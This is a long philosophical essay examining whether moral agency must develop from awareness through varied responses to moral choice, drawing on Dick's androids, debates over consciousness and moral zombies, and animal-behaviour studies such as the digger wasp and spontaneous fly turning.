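# Does moral agency have to develop, from awareness through varied responses to moral choice?

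## The argument from awareness to moral choice

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be morally responsible for what one does. Adult humans are the standard example of moral agents, while babies are usually thought to lack this capacity. A baby who pulls her sister's hair causes real pain, but no sensible person blames her for it. She is still a moral patient, meaning that her interests count morally whether or not she is a moral agent. Most people would say that a dog is a moral patient too.

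Babies grow into moral agents over several years. Philosophers disagree about whether this development is part of what makes someone a moral agent or only the way human beings happen to acquire the capacity. The developmental claim is that moral agency requires a past that ran from awareness through varied responses to moral choice. If that is true, a being built with adult capacities and ready-made responses can only imitate moral agency, however well it behaves.

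The claim is harder to judge because "moral agency" has several meanings. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) compares some published definitions and finds that they describe different things. The philosopher Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those we expect to meet the demands of morality, who have duties and are open to praise and blame. Semler points out that something might have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar does not say which are essential. Gary Watson bases his definition on competence in moral matters, which he ties to governing oneself and being answerable to others.

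A five-year-old may be a moral agent in one sense but not in others. If she gives half her cake to another child because he is hungry, she acts for a moral reason. Yet few adults would say that she has a duty of charity, and fewer would seriously blame her for eating the whole cake. Semler combines two of these senses in a working definition of a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions.

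*Moral Agency*, a philosophy thesis (Nailer, 2022), offers a schema loose enough to fit most definitions of moral agency. In this schema, moral agents have certain abilities, which enable certain actions and make it appropriate to respond to the agents in certain ways, for instance with praise or blame. The schema describes what an agent can do now, so anyone who wants to add a requirement about the agent's past has to argue for it.

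### The essay and its replicants

*Artificial Intelligence and Moral Agency in Science Fiction*, a June 2025 essay in The Texas Orator, makes one such argument. The Texas Orator is a nonpartisan political publication run by students at the University of Texas at Austin. Its editors call it peer-reviewed, but its editorial standards use "peer-review" to mean an in-house editing process with several steps, and the editors on its staff list are students of economics, finance, English and similar subjects. The essay therefore carries little scholarly authority, but it is a good place to start because it lays out the steps of the argument in order, so readers can examine each one.

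The essayist defines moral agency as the ability to tell right from wrong and to apply normative frameworks to one's decisions. The essayist's account begins with the thalamus, which relays a stimulus to the cortex. The cortex then communicates with the temporoparietal region to produce interoception, an awareness of one's own physical state. The essayist argues that this awareness takes human beings beyond instinct and gives them a continuum of nearly infinite possible responses, so that a slight change in the stimulus can produce an entirely different reaction.

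The essayist gives an example in which one man runs from a striped tiger but fights a spotted one. Another man runs from the spotted tiger and then fights it with a spear, and runs from the striped one and then fights it with an axe. The responses differ from tiger to tiger and from man to man, but the example does not show that awareness produces the differences, because the essayist stipulates that the men are self-aware. The example also has nothing moral in it yet, since both men are trying to stay alive.

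The essayist traces morality to evolution. In this account, early humans lived by immediate physical confrontation, and natural selection favoured behaviour that reduced conflict and promoted cooperation. Over time people developed higher cognition, ethical reasoning and eventually legal systems that enforce judgements of right and wrong. Within that framework they came to prefer the more "rational" responses on the continuum.

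The essayist's next example is the artificial humanoids of Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). The essayist calls them replicants and says the Tyrell Corporation made them, but both names come from the 1982 film *Blade Runner*. In the novel they are androids made by the Rosen Association. These beings want to live, show some semblance of emotion and react against their treatment as slaves, so they appear to grasp that slavery is wrong. The essayist grants that they may be functional equivalents of human beings, in that they do the same things, but denies that they are ontological equivalents, or the same kind of thing. On the essayist's account, human awareness led to varied responses and then to moral agency, whereas the replicants, whose genetic makeup a corporation designed, skipped the first two steps. The essayist writes that one has to "experience the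 responses first" before deciding which of them best promote welfare.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the replicants lack awareness, but The Texas Orator's essayist gives no evidence for it. The closest thing to a reason is that replicants are designed rather than naturally selected. But that is a fact about how they came to exist, whereas awareness is a matter of what they are like once they do. Inferring a lack of awareness from their origin requires a further premise, perhaps that only natural selection can produce awareness, and the essayist neither states nor defends one. The essayist later discusses Rachael Rosen, an android who fails the test that identifies androids and yet shows signs of emotional depth, and concedes that it is hard to establish whether her feelings are real or an advanced simulation. The same difficulty applies to the other replicants.

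Dick's novel does not settle the matter either. The bounty hunter Rick Deckard begins with the official view that androids feel no empathy for humans or for each other, and he uses an empathy test to find his targets. As Galvan shows in *Entering the Posthuman Collective*, the story repeatedly departs from this view. Rachael tells Deckard that she and one of his victims had been very close friends for almost two years. After he kills the last three fugitives, she pushes his goat off a roof, out of jealousy or to avenge her friends, and neither motive fits a creature that feels nothing. The test also looks unreliable, because most of its questions describe cruelty to animals of a kind that was ordinary before the novel's war. Galvan cites the critic Judith Kerman's remark that an indifferent answer would not distinguish an android from a modern American. But the novel also contains evidence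 for the official view, as when three androids calmly mutilate a rare spider while a horrified human watches. The essayist has assumed an answer to a question that Dick left open and that readers could reasonably answer either way.

The essayist makes a separate argument about how machines process stimuli, drawing on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a comparison of brains with neural networks. The argument from awareness to moral choice does not depend on this one.

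### The argument as premises

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be aware.
2. A moral agent must be capable of varied responses.
3. The agent must have lived through those responses before it can choose among them.
4. Moral choice consists in choosing the responses that best serve welfare.
5. A being that reaches the same capacities by another route is not a moral agent.

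It follows that a designed being with pre-set responses is not a moral agent. A response is pre-set if something other than the being's own experience or reasoning fixed it before the being faced the situation.

"Aware" in premise 1 is imprecise. The essayist's brain science concerns a sense of the body's condition, the essay's headings use the term self-awareness, and a reader may well take the word to mean phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Still, one could in principle check premises 1, 2 and 4 against a being as it is today. But under premise 5, a being that would pass every such check could still not count as a moral agent, purely because of where its capacities came from.

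Premise 3 can be read in two ways. It may mean that a being can learn to choose well among responses only by living through them. Premise 5 would then be unnecessary, because no being would ever have the capacities without the past. Or premise 3 may mean that living through the responses matters in itself, even for a being that could choose just as well without having done so. Premise 5 would then add something to the argument, but premise 3 would assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

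The essayist supports the argument with a history of the human species. Even if every detail is right, the history shows only that human beings became moral agents this way, and the essayist needs to show that every moral agent must. Every adult moral agent anyone has met also once had milk teeth, but nobody infers that milk teeth are a condition of moral agency, because they don't help explain how a person recognises a reason or deserves blame. To show that awareness and varied experience are different, the essayist would have to argue either that they supply some ability nothing else could supply or that having gone through them is part of being responsible, but does neither.

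The essayist makes a related slip in the summary. The essayist reasons that even if awareness led to varied responses and then to moral agency in human beings, a replicant's moral agency need not have arisen the same way. That is right, and it is a reason not to infer the early steps from the last one. But it does not show that the early steps are missing, still less that the last one is. The essayist also first grants that replicants have moral agency, questioning only its origin, and then treats them as merely simulating moral reasoning. The final verdict, that AI lacks "the same moral agency as human beings" in substance, is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that an artificial agent's moral agency would have a different origin, which is true and fairly harmless, or that an artificial being has no moral agency at all. Only the stronger conclusion makes the argument interesting, and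 it needs premise 5.

### Selection, trial and error, and foresight

The essay treats three separate processes as the same, and it doesn't make clear who the "one" is who has to experience the responses first. In the evolutionary passage, the varied responses belong to a long line of ancestors, most of whom never made a choice. By the end, they belong to an individual who looks back over them and decides.

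In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Daniel Dennett (1994) distinguishes kinds of creatures using a model he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test, which he admits is outrageously oversimplified. On the ground floor are Darwinian creatures. Genetic mutation and recombination produce a variety of organisms, which are tested in the world, and the better designs survive. Individual organisms at this level do not learn better responses. Those with bad responses die or leave fewer descendants, so the improvement appears in the population.

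Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, are one floor up. Their design is not wholly fixed at birth. They try out actions one by one until something works, and built-in reinforcers make them repeat it. A single animal thus lives through varied responses and changes as a result, which is the closest match to what premise 3 describes. The method is risky because an early error may be fatal.

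Popperian creatures, named for the philosopher Karl Popper, avoid that danger by rejecting bad options before acting on them. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, describes this as running internal experiments "offline". It requires what Dennett calls an inner environment, something in the creature's head that holds enough information about the outer world that the options it favours would mostly turn out well in practice. Dennett insists on a non-miraculous explanation of how the information got there, but he does not require the creature to have gathered all of it itself. He stresses that humans get much of it from other people, through language and culture.

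Moral choice is much more like weighing options before a single act than like any of the levels below it. A woman who has never betrayed a friend can see what a betrayal would do to him and decide against it without trying it first, and we would think worse of her if she did try it. She has no doubt learned from other experiences, her own and other people's, so a defender of the developmental claim could fall back on the weaker claim that her foresight requires some lived experience. That premise is more plausible than the essayist's, but it leaves open how much experience is enough and whether it has to be her own.

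A designed being has no evolutionary ancestry of its own, but no individual human lived through selection across generations either. A newborn already has the responses that selection produced, and these are pre-set by the definition above because something other than the baby's experience or reasoning fixed them. Natural selection also doesn't guarantee flexibility. In Dennett's favourite example, a researcher named Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Their response is a product of natural selection, and it is about as rigid as a response can be.

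Whether a designed being lacks trial and error, or foresight, depends on the particular being, and we can't tell just from the fact that it was designed. Dick's androids seem to have both. They have escaped from Mars and lived among human beings for a while, and before Deckard arrives, the last three work out a plan to outwit him.

### Historical and nonhistorical conditions

Philosophers call a requirement historical if it concerns how someone came to be as they are, and nonhistorical if it concerns only what they are like now. Being a war veteran is a historical matter, because a man with a soldier's skills and scars and vivid false memories of combat is not a veteran if he never served. Fluency in Portuguese is nonhistorical. Nearly everyone who speaks it fluently learned through years of mistakes and corrections, but a woman who somehow woke up after a blow to the head able to hold a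 conversation in it would also be fluent. The claim that moral agency has to develop makes it resemble being a veteran. Opponents of the claim think that moral agency resembles fluency, and they sometimes argue for this with imaginary beings such as Swampman, who is an exact duplicate of a man but has no past of his own.

John Martin Fischer, whose views Nailer discusses at length, argues that a person's history matters to whether she is responsible. He objects to theories on which a person is responsible so long as the parts of her mind fit together in the right way. He points out that a hypnotist, or a neurophysiologist using electronic stimulation, could produce the same fit, and we would hardly hold the victim responsible for what she then did.

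Nailer replies that this conflates punishment with blame. He lists six things that people call blame, from the bare judgement that someone is bad, through indignation and its open expression, to social censure and punishment. It may well be unfair to punish someone for what a manipulator made of him, but a private judgement that he is now cruel imposes no burden on him and is fair if it is accurate, whatever made him cruel. This seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes a good deal. Nailer allows that blame its target can see, even a disapproving look, may be unfair to people who had no control over how their character was formed, and visible blame is much of what people mean by holding someone responsible.

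Still, Fischer's position supports the essayist less than it might seem to. In the passages that Nailer quotes, Fischer objects to particular interventions, such as hypnosis, brainwashing and electronic stimulation, and requires that the mechanism behind an action be responsive to reasons. He does not require that the agent have passed through a fixed sequence of stages. He can therefore rule out some pasts without accepting premise 5, which prescribes a single correct one.

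Galen Strawson, whom Nailer takes as the extreme case, argues that true moral responsibility would require people to be responsible for the way they are, and that nobody can be, because heredity and early experience shape even our efforts to change ourselves. A critic who disqualifies the androids because they did not determine their own starting point has to explain why the same objection does not disqualify everyone else.

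## Awareness and consciousness

Premise 1 of the essayist's argument is that a moral agent must be aware. Whether that is true depends on what "aware" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four kinds of awareness

The most basic kind of awareness is detecting one's surroundings. A beaver detects the sound of running water, and an automatic door detects a shopper. In this sense, anything with a working sensor is aware of something.

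Awareness of one's own body or self is a different kind of awareness, and the interoception in the essayist's account is a simple form of it. A phone also monitors its own battery and temperature, but nobody thinks it has a sense of self. It takes much more than interoception or such monitoring to think of oneself as the person who broke a promise yesterday and may have to answer for it tomorrow.

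Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, memory and the control of action. A woman is access conscious of her neighbour's limp if she can remember it, mention it to her husband and offer to carry the neighbour's shopping because of it. These abilities don't show whether noticing the limp felt like anything. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of experience, such as how a pain hurts or how a red square looks. Sentience is narrower and covers only experiences that feel good or bad. Semler points out that seeing a square may feel like something without being pleasant or unpleasant.

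Philosophers illustrate the difference between access and phenomenal consciousness by imagining a "zombie", a being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away but feel no pain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible.

The essayist needs a kind of awareness that moral agents must have and replicants lack, and of the four kinds, only phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, seems to fit. Replicants can see and hear, so they register their surroundings. The essayist also gives no reason to think that they lack bodily awareness and can't tell when they are injured. Access consciousness is more plausible as a requirement. Semler treats it as plainly necessary for moral agency, and it is hard to see how anyone could act for a reason that was unavailable to her thinking and had no effect on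 what she did. But Dick's androids remember, plan and adapt, so they seem to have it. Phenomenal consciousness is the only kind that a being might lack while behaving just as we do. The essayist therefore has to claim that moral agents must have it and give some evidence that replicants don't.

### Shame, punishment and moral zombies

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma defends the claim about felt experience by starting from accountability. He holds that moral standards apply to a moral agent's behaviour and that the agent must answer for it under those standards. He names two capacities that philosophers generally require for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. If A injects B with a drug that makes B helplessly furious, B has not freely chosen what he does next. Knowing right from wrong takes several abilities, including recognising which facts make a moral rule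 apply, for example that the rule against harming people covers pointing a loaded gun at a man's head and pulling the trigger.

Himma admits that this description does not mention consciousness, but he thinks both capacities presuppose it. Free choice involves deliberation, which he takes to be conscious. He thinks accountability also presupposes consciousness, because praise, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

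This is persuasive about punishment. A prison sentence is pointless if the prisoner cannot mind it. But punishment is only one of the things on Nailer's list of what people call blame. A historian can accurately judge that a long-dead general acted cruelly, even though the general can no longer feel shame. He could once feel it, but the historian's evidence is what he did and why. Semler makes a similar point about praise. If we praise people to make them happy, praising a being that cannot be happy is useless, but the being may still deserve the credit. The point about deliberation also has a gap. To weigh two options, a person has to hold both in mind and compare them, and access consciousness is enough for that. Anyone who thinks deliberation requires more has to show that the weighing must also feel like something.

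In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) tries to show that feeling matters to moral agency even before questions of praise or blame arise. She imagines creatures that do everything human moral agents do, including giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel no pain, guilt or sympathy. These creatures could do good and harm, as hurricanes can, but that alone would not make them moral agents. She thinks the idea that they could be moral agents is incoherent.

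Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain. Her view does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by extrapolating from other pains, but a creature that has never felt anything has nothing to extrapolate from.

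Her other main argument is that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything. For an AI without feelings, she writes, "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its weight. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some passion.

In a footnote, Véliz comes close to the essayist's step from awareness to varied responses. She accepts the objection that genes and culture programme human beings too, but replies that the problem with algorithms is that they have no feelings to help them modify their programming. A woman with a religious education, by contrast, may feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life. This is a better reason for linking awareness with variety than any in the essay. But a moral zombie with the same upbringing would, by definition,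 act just as the woman does, and would therefore change course too. So what feeling adds to moral agency can't simply be that ability.

Véliz also worries that if algorithms are treated as moral agents, the people who designed and deployed them may escape blame. This is a good reason to be slow to blame a machine, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could be a moral agent. Blaming the machine also doesn't have to excuse those people, since a court can convict both a burglar and the person who hired him.

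Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* sets out the "organic view", which reaches a similar conclusion from biology. On this view, a moral agent needs a kind of rationality that includes empathy. This requires sentience, which in turn requires a biological sort of self-organisation and self-maintenance. Torrance allows that the view may be wrong and asks only that people take it seriously. The essay gives no reason to think that a computer feels nothing, and the organic view would supply one. But it would not obviously exclude replicants, since they have genes too.

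### A series of prerequisites

There is a scholarly relative of the essayist's sequence. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, set out a series of conditions that a moral agent has to meet:

1. It has a suitable body and lives among other moral agents.
2. It is alive.
3. It has sophisticated concepts, including an explicit concept of morality.
4. It is aware of itself as the one who acts.
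5. It can communicate its moral agency through signs, though gestures or pictures would do.

They adapt the series from Jordan Zlatev, whose hierarchy runs from life through consciousness and signs to language. Each level of his hierarchy depends on the one before and makes the next possible.

Some of these conditions are less demanding than they look. Parthemore and Whitby, drawing on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, define a living system as one that continually produces the components that produce it and maintains its own boundary with the outside. Such a system need not have evolved naturally or be biological in the usual sense.

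The condition on concepts requires more. A moral agent has to be able to get from "it is wrong to do this to me" to "it is wrong for me to do this to him". The self-awareness in the fourth condition also goes well beyond interoception. Parthemore and Whitby distinguish an implicit sense of self, which an agent has when acting in the here and now without self-reflection, from an explicit concept of oneself. A moral agent needs the explicit kind, because a woman cannot hold herself responsible for a theft unless she can think that she, and not the man next to her, committed it.

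This order is one of logical dependence, whereas the developmental claim is about order in time. A square has to be a rectangle, but it doesn't have to be a rectangle first and become a square later. Similarly, full self-awareness may depend on having concepts even if both arrive together. Parthemore and Whitby say that history matters for many practical reasons, but they allow that a moral agent could in principle have a past as peculiar as Swampman's. When they discuss how children come to use signs, they add that an unusual course of development should not by itself rule out moral agency. Zlatev rejects their position on Swampman, so a defender of an order in time would not be alone. But that defender would need a separate argument for it, because knowing that one capacity depends on another doesn't tell us how quickly a being could acquire them.

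It is also unclear whether the series requires felt experience. Parthemore and Whitby hold that nothing has concepts without some level of consciousness. Yet they describe conscious thought as systematically structured and under the thinker's own control, which fits access consciousness at least as well as felt experience. They think each of their conditions is necessary for moral agency, but they do not offer the conditions as a definition, and they invite anyone who believes in a moral agent that lacks one to explain why it should still count.

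### What a being without feelings could do

Semler argues that a robot could have the capacities that moral agency requires without being phenomenally conscious. She imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any sophisticated capacity, but cannot make it conscious.

Semler begins with action. People drive without being conscious of every press of the brake, so at least some actions need no accompanying feeling. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, who takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country. Holding that belief doesn't feel like anything to Kaitlyn, and she may never think about it. Desires are harder because wanting often feels like something, but Thea can want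 a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any pang for it.

Semler argues that moral agents also need moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but she says they are not moral agents because they lack concepts such as wrongness. One objection is that nobody can have the concept of pain without having felt any. She replies that we also have a third-personal concept of pain, which we use whenever we think about someone else's. A being with only that concept would know that people want to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. It would lack part of the concept, but nobody has the whole of any concept, and Semler thinks the missing part is not needed for knowing one's obligations.

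The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she could not grasp how colours calm or cheer people, because those effects depend on how the colours look. Semler answers that it would be far too strict to deny her the concept of red on those grounds, and that she could learn that blue calms people and even why it does. Rodogno also argues that people need emotions during their moral development to grasp what "morally wrong" means. Semler grants that emotions matter in human moral learning, but suggests that a different being might learn the concept another way, from examples or explicit definitions.

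The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it against the short route and choose accordingly. Semler argues that Aleks could do all of this without feeling anything, since he could learn that someone is in pain in other ways, such as by being told. Véliz holds that an agent must also feel moved by its reasons. Semler thinks Véliz is treating the way humans usually decide as a requirement for every agent.

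Moral understanding is the last and most demanding of the four. Someone might follow a moral rulebook perfectly without knowing why its rules are right. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities this person lacks. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. Semler adds that we can understand moral matters well beyond our own experience. A person who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that someone else is one, and we think it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

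The four capacities might not be enough without a motive to act well. Semler accepts that feelings are a strong motive for human beings, who enjoy helping and feel guilty when they don't. But most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and accept that people sometimes do the right thing because it is right. She concludes that moral motivation without feelings is possible. A being without feelings could want others to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

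That reply is incomplete. A man who visits his sick aunt out of duty, without enjoying it, shows that people don't always aim at pleasure, but not that a being incapable of feeling could care about anyone. Semler also needs the claim that a desire doesn't have to be felt, and she has an account of desire that supports it. Many philosophers define desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action. They call this account Humean, so both sides of the dispute can appeal to Hume. Even if belief alone never moves anyone to act, an unfelt desire might supply the missing motivation, and Véliz has to show that it could not.

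The step about moral understanding is weaker. Everyone in Semler's examples of human understanding can feel something. The man who has never been a refugee has presumably been frightened and has lost things he loved. She also argues that Mel, who has been sad, cannot claim on that basis to understand depression, and she concludes that Mel's own sadness would not be the source of such understanding. But the example shows only that ordinary sadness is not enough. It doesn't show that someone who had never felt anything could understand depression just as well.

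Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is somewhat speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt a little pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality.

Véliz's opponents could start with a man born without a sense of smell. He can learn that rotten eggs disgust his guests and open a window for their sake. He understands why they mind, because other things have disgusted him. If he had never had an unpleasant experience, it would be much less clear what he understood when he said the smell was unpleasant for them. He would know that people avoid it and call it bad, but he would have to take their word that it was bad. That is some reason to side with Véliz, but not proof. Semler can point out that it would be strange to treat a zombie that has harmed someone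 like a falling branch if it can explain why the harm was wrong and offers to compensate the victim.

Premise 1 is therefore well supported if "aware" means access conscious, but then it doesn't exclude the replicants. If "aware" means having felt experience, the premise is plausible, but nobody has established it.

### Awareness and flexible behaviour

In the essay, awareness also has to come before varied responses and produce them. If awareness means registering the surroundings, this is trivially true, since a man can't react differently to stripes and spots unless he can tell them apart. If it means access consciousness, it hardly comes before varied responses, because information available to memory, reasoning and action is already information a creature can use flexibly. The order is a serious question only if awareness means felt experience.

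In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka link felt experience to what they call unlimited associative learning. This is much more open-ended than the associative learning found in many simple animals. A sea slug, for instance, can learn to pull in its gill at a light touch that has regularly come just before a shock. An animal capable of unlimited associative learning can learn that a new combination of features predicts food even if none of those features does so alone. It can also connect events separated in time, build new associations on old ones, and revise the value it gives to something when circumstances change.

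Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this ability as a marker of minimal consciousness, the simplest kind of felt experience. They list features that researchers with different theories associate with consciousness, such as binding many signals into one perception, selective attention, holding information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that open-ended learning needs all these features working together, so an animal that learns this way is very probably conscious. Vertebrates generally qualify, as do octopuses and their relatives and some arthropods, such as honeybees, but an animal that doesn't qualify may still be conscious.

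If they are right, felt experience and open-ended learning evolved together. That supports part of the essayist's argument, because any animal that lives through varied responses and learns from them in this open-ended way is already aware. But it doesn't support a sequence in which awareness comes first. It also makes the verdict on replicants harder to defend, since they appear to learn as flexibly as people do.

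The main objection is that every feature on the list concerns what a system does with information, and a system might do all of it without feeling anything. Computer programs can learn the value of a combination of signals and revise it later, yet few people take this as proof that they feel. Animals' nervous systems, however, share ancestry with ours and work in broadly similar ways, so open-ended learning is fairly good evidence of feeling in a crow and much weaker evidence in a computer.

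Søvik (2022), in *How a non‑conscious robot could be an agent*, describes individual human development in a sequence closer to the essayist's. In this account, people start life without free will, and innate desires or chance determine a child's first choices. The child experiences the results as good or bad and remembers them, and these memories begin to influence later choices. Those choices bring new experiences, which change what the child remembers. Over time, a self forms that partly causes its own content, and as it forms, the person gains more free will and responsibility.

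Yet Søvik thinks that a robot without phenomenal consciousness could to a large degree have the same free will and responsibility. In his theory, the most important condition is that a self built up from past choices influences new ones. He therefore requires a past but largely drops the requirement of felt experience, whereas Parthemore and Whitby require consciousness but not a past. Someone could therefore accept that moral agency requires consciousness without accepting that it requires a past, or the reverse.

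Researchers in 2026 have no generally accepted test for consciousness in AI systems. Most doubt that existing systems are conscious, but many take the possibility seriously for later ones. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median estimates were 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Other researchers check systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, though they disagree about which theory is right. A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence, because it has learned from so much human writing about feelings. The philosopher Tom McClelland (2025) argues that we have no good grounds for deciding whether AI systems are conscious and may never have any.

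## Varied responses and the ability to do otherwise

Premise 2 of the essayist's argument is that a moral agent must be capable of varied responses. Most people would find this plausible, because a creature that always does the same thing seems to be following a routine, not deciding anything. The usual example is a wasp.

### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside. Then she comes out and pulls it in for her young to eat. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. As philosophers tell the story, an experimenter moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went back inside every time. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. Dennett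 used it to describe a fear about free will, that humans are sphexish too but less obviously so.

The wasps' behaviour varied more than the story implies. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repeats in 1879. But Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species. After two or three trials, the first wasp he tested there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions, which suited his view that instinct explained insect behaviour.

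Later tests gave mixed results too. A grasshopper-hunting wasp tested by the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham dropped the extra visit after four repeats on two days and after seven on another. The ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repeats from a related species, while Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from another. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

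Some of the repetition also serves a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the burrow.

The wasp is therefore a poor example of a creature with only one response, but the story helps show what is wrong with a fixed routine. Repetition alone is harmless. A nurse may check the name on a patient's wristband before every injection, and nobody would call her sphexish, because each check has a point and she would stop if it didn't. The wasp in the story looks foolish because she inspects a burrow she has just inspected.

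Baerends found that each of his wasps looked after several nests at once. She visited a nest, checked the larva and the remaining caterpillars, and adjusted how much food she brought later that day or even the next. Baerends confirmed this by changing the number of caterpillars himself. Varying her behaviour with the larva's needs is more impressive, and much more useful, than eventually escaping the loop by doing something different on the twenty-first try.

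### Variation from within

In the essayist's tiger example, the men's responses change when the tiger changes. Many animals also vary what they do when nothing around them has changed. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) describe gluing fruit flies to small hooks and suspending them inside an evenly lit white drum. For thirty minutes, the researchers measured how hard each fly tried to turn left or right. The flies kept making sharp turns even though they had nothing to look at.

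Simple noise in the fly's brain does not explain the timing of its turns. If it did, the gaps between turns should look like the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter, where each click is independent of the last. The flies' gaps did not fit that pattern. Shuffling the order of a fly's gaps also removed some of the structure in the original sequence, so the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns. Maye and colleagues concluded that the turns came from largely deterministic processes in the brain, which are so sensitive to tiny differences that nobody could predict exactly what a fly would do next.

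Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, collects similar findings from other simple animals. A leech's isolated nervous system responds to the same electrical pulse sometimes with a swimming movement and sometimes with a crawling one. Flies in a tube usually run towards a light, but not every fly does so every time. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, gave groups of flies a choice between a bright passage and a dark one. About 70% chose the bright passage, and the researchers attribute the split both to lasting differences between individual flies and to spontaneity.

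Brembs argues that evolution favours this variability because other animals exploit predictable ones. When a fish senses a sudden disturbance on one side, it darts the other way. The tentacled snake triggers this reflex with a part of its body further back, so the fish darts into the snake's mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch because it runs from a puff of air at an angle predators can't predict.

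In a 2009 essay in *Nature*, the neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg went further, concluding from such evidence that humans are free in so far as their behaviour is "self-initiated and adaptive" (quoted in BioEdge). He wrote that even the bacterium *E. coli* acts as well as reacts (quoted in The Information Philosopher, a website on free will). It alternates between swimming forward and tumbling randomly to face a new direction, and its receptors adjust this pattern so that it finds food.

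That is far too broad as an account of moral agency, though it may be a useful account of one kind of freedom. By this standard the bacterium is free, but nobody thinks it could be guilty of anything. Brembs accepts that variability is not enough for responsibility, pointing out that nobody would blame a person for harm done by convulsions during an epileptic seizure. He favours a two-stage model, in which one process generates options and another selects among them according to the agent's reasons, desires and character. Only the second stage could make the result a moral choice, and a fly's turn in an empty white drum does not show whether the fly has that stage in the relevant form.

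The fly research also weakens the essayist's link between awareness and variety. Brembs says the brain property that makes varied behaviour possible does not depend on consciousness. The leech's isolated nervous system supports this claim, since few people would think it is aware of choosing between swimming and crawling.

### Pre-set variety

Natural selection shaped the circuits that make a fly unpredictable long before the fly hatched. It didn't fix any particular turn in advance, but it did fix the process that produces the turns, and the fly's own experience and reasoning played no part in that. A robot can be unpredictable in the same way. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots whose behaviour varies although a purely deterministic process controls them, and an observer can't work out exactly where the variation comes from.

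Responses can also, in principle, vary enormously even when every one is fixed in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a team of programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. They write one side of each as if it came from a particular person, say Block's Aunt Bertha. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far.

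This machine would talk about gardening with a gardener and console someone whose dog had died. It would always have a reply, yet Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his moves are varied and brilliant but none of them is his own idea.

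The list would be far too long to write out. Suppose the person can say only 1,000 different things at each turn and the machine has one reply ready for each possible history of the conversation. It needs 1,000 entries for the first turn and a million for the second, because any of 1,000 remarks can follow each of the 1,000 possible openings. In general, turn *t* needs 1,000^*t* entries, so the tenth turn alone needs 10^30. At a billion entries a second, writing those would take about 32 trillion years.

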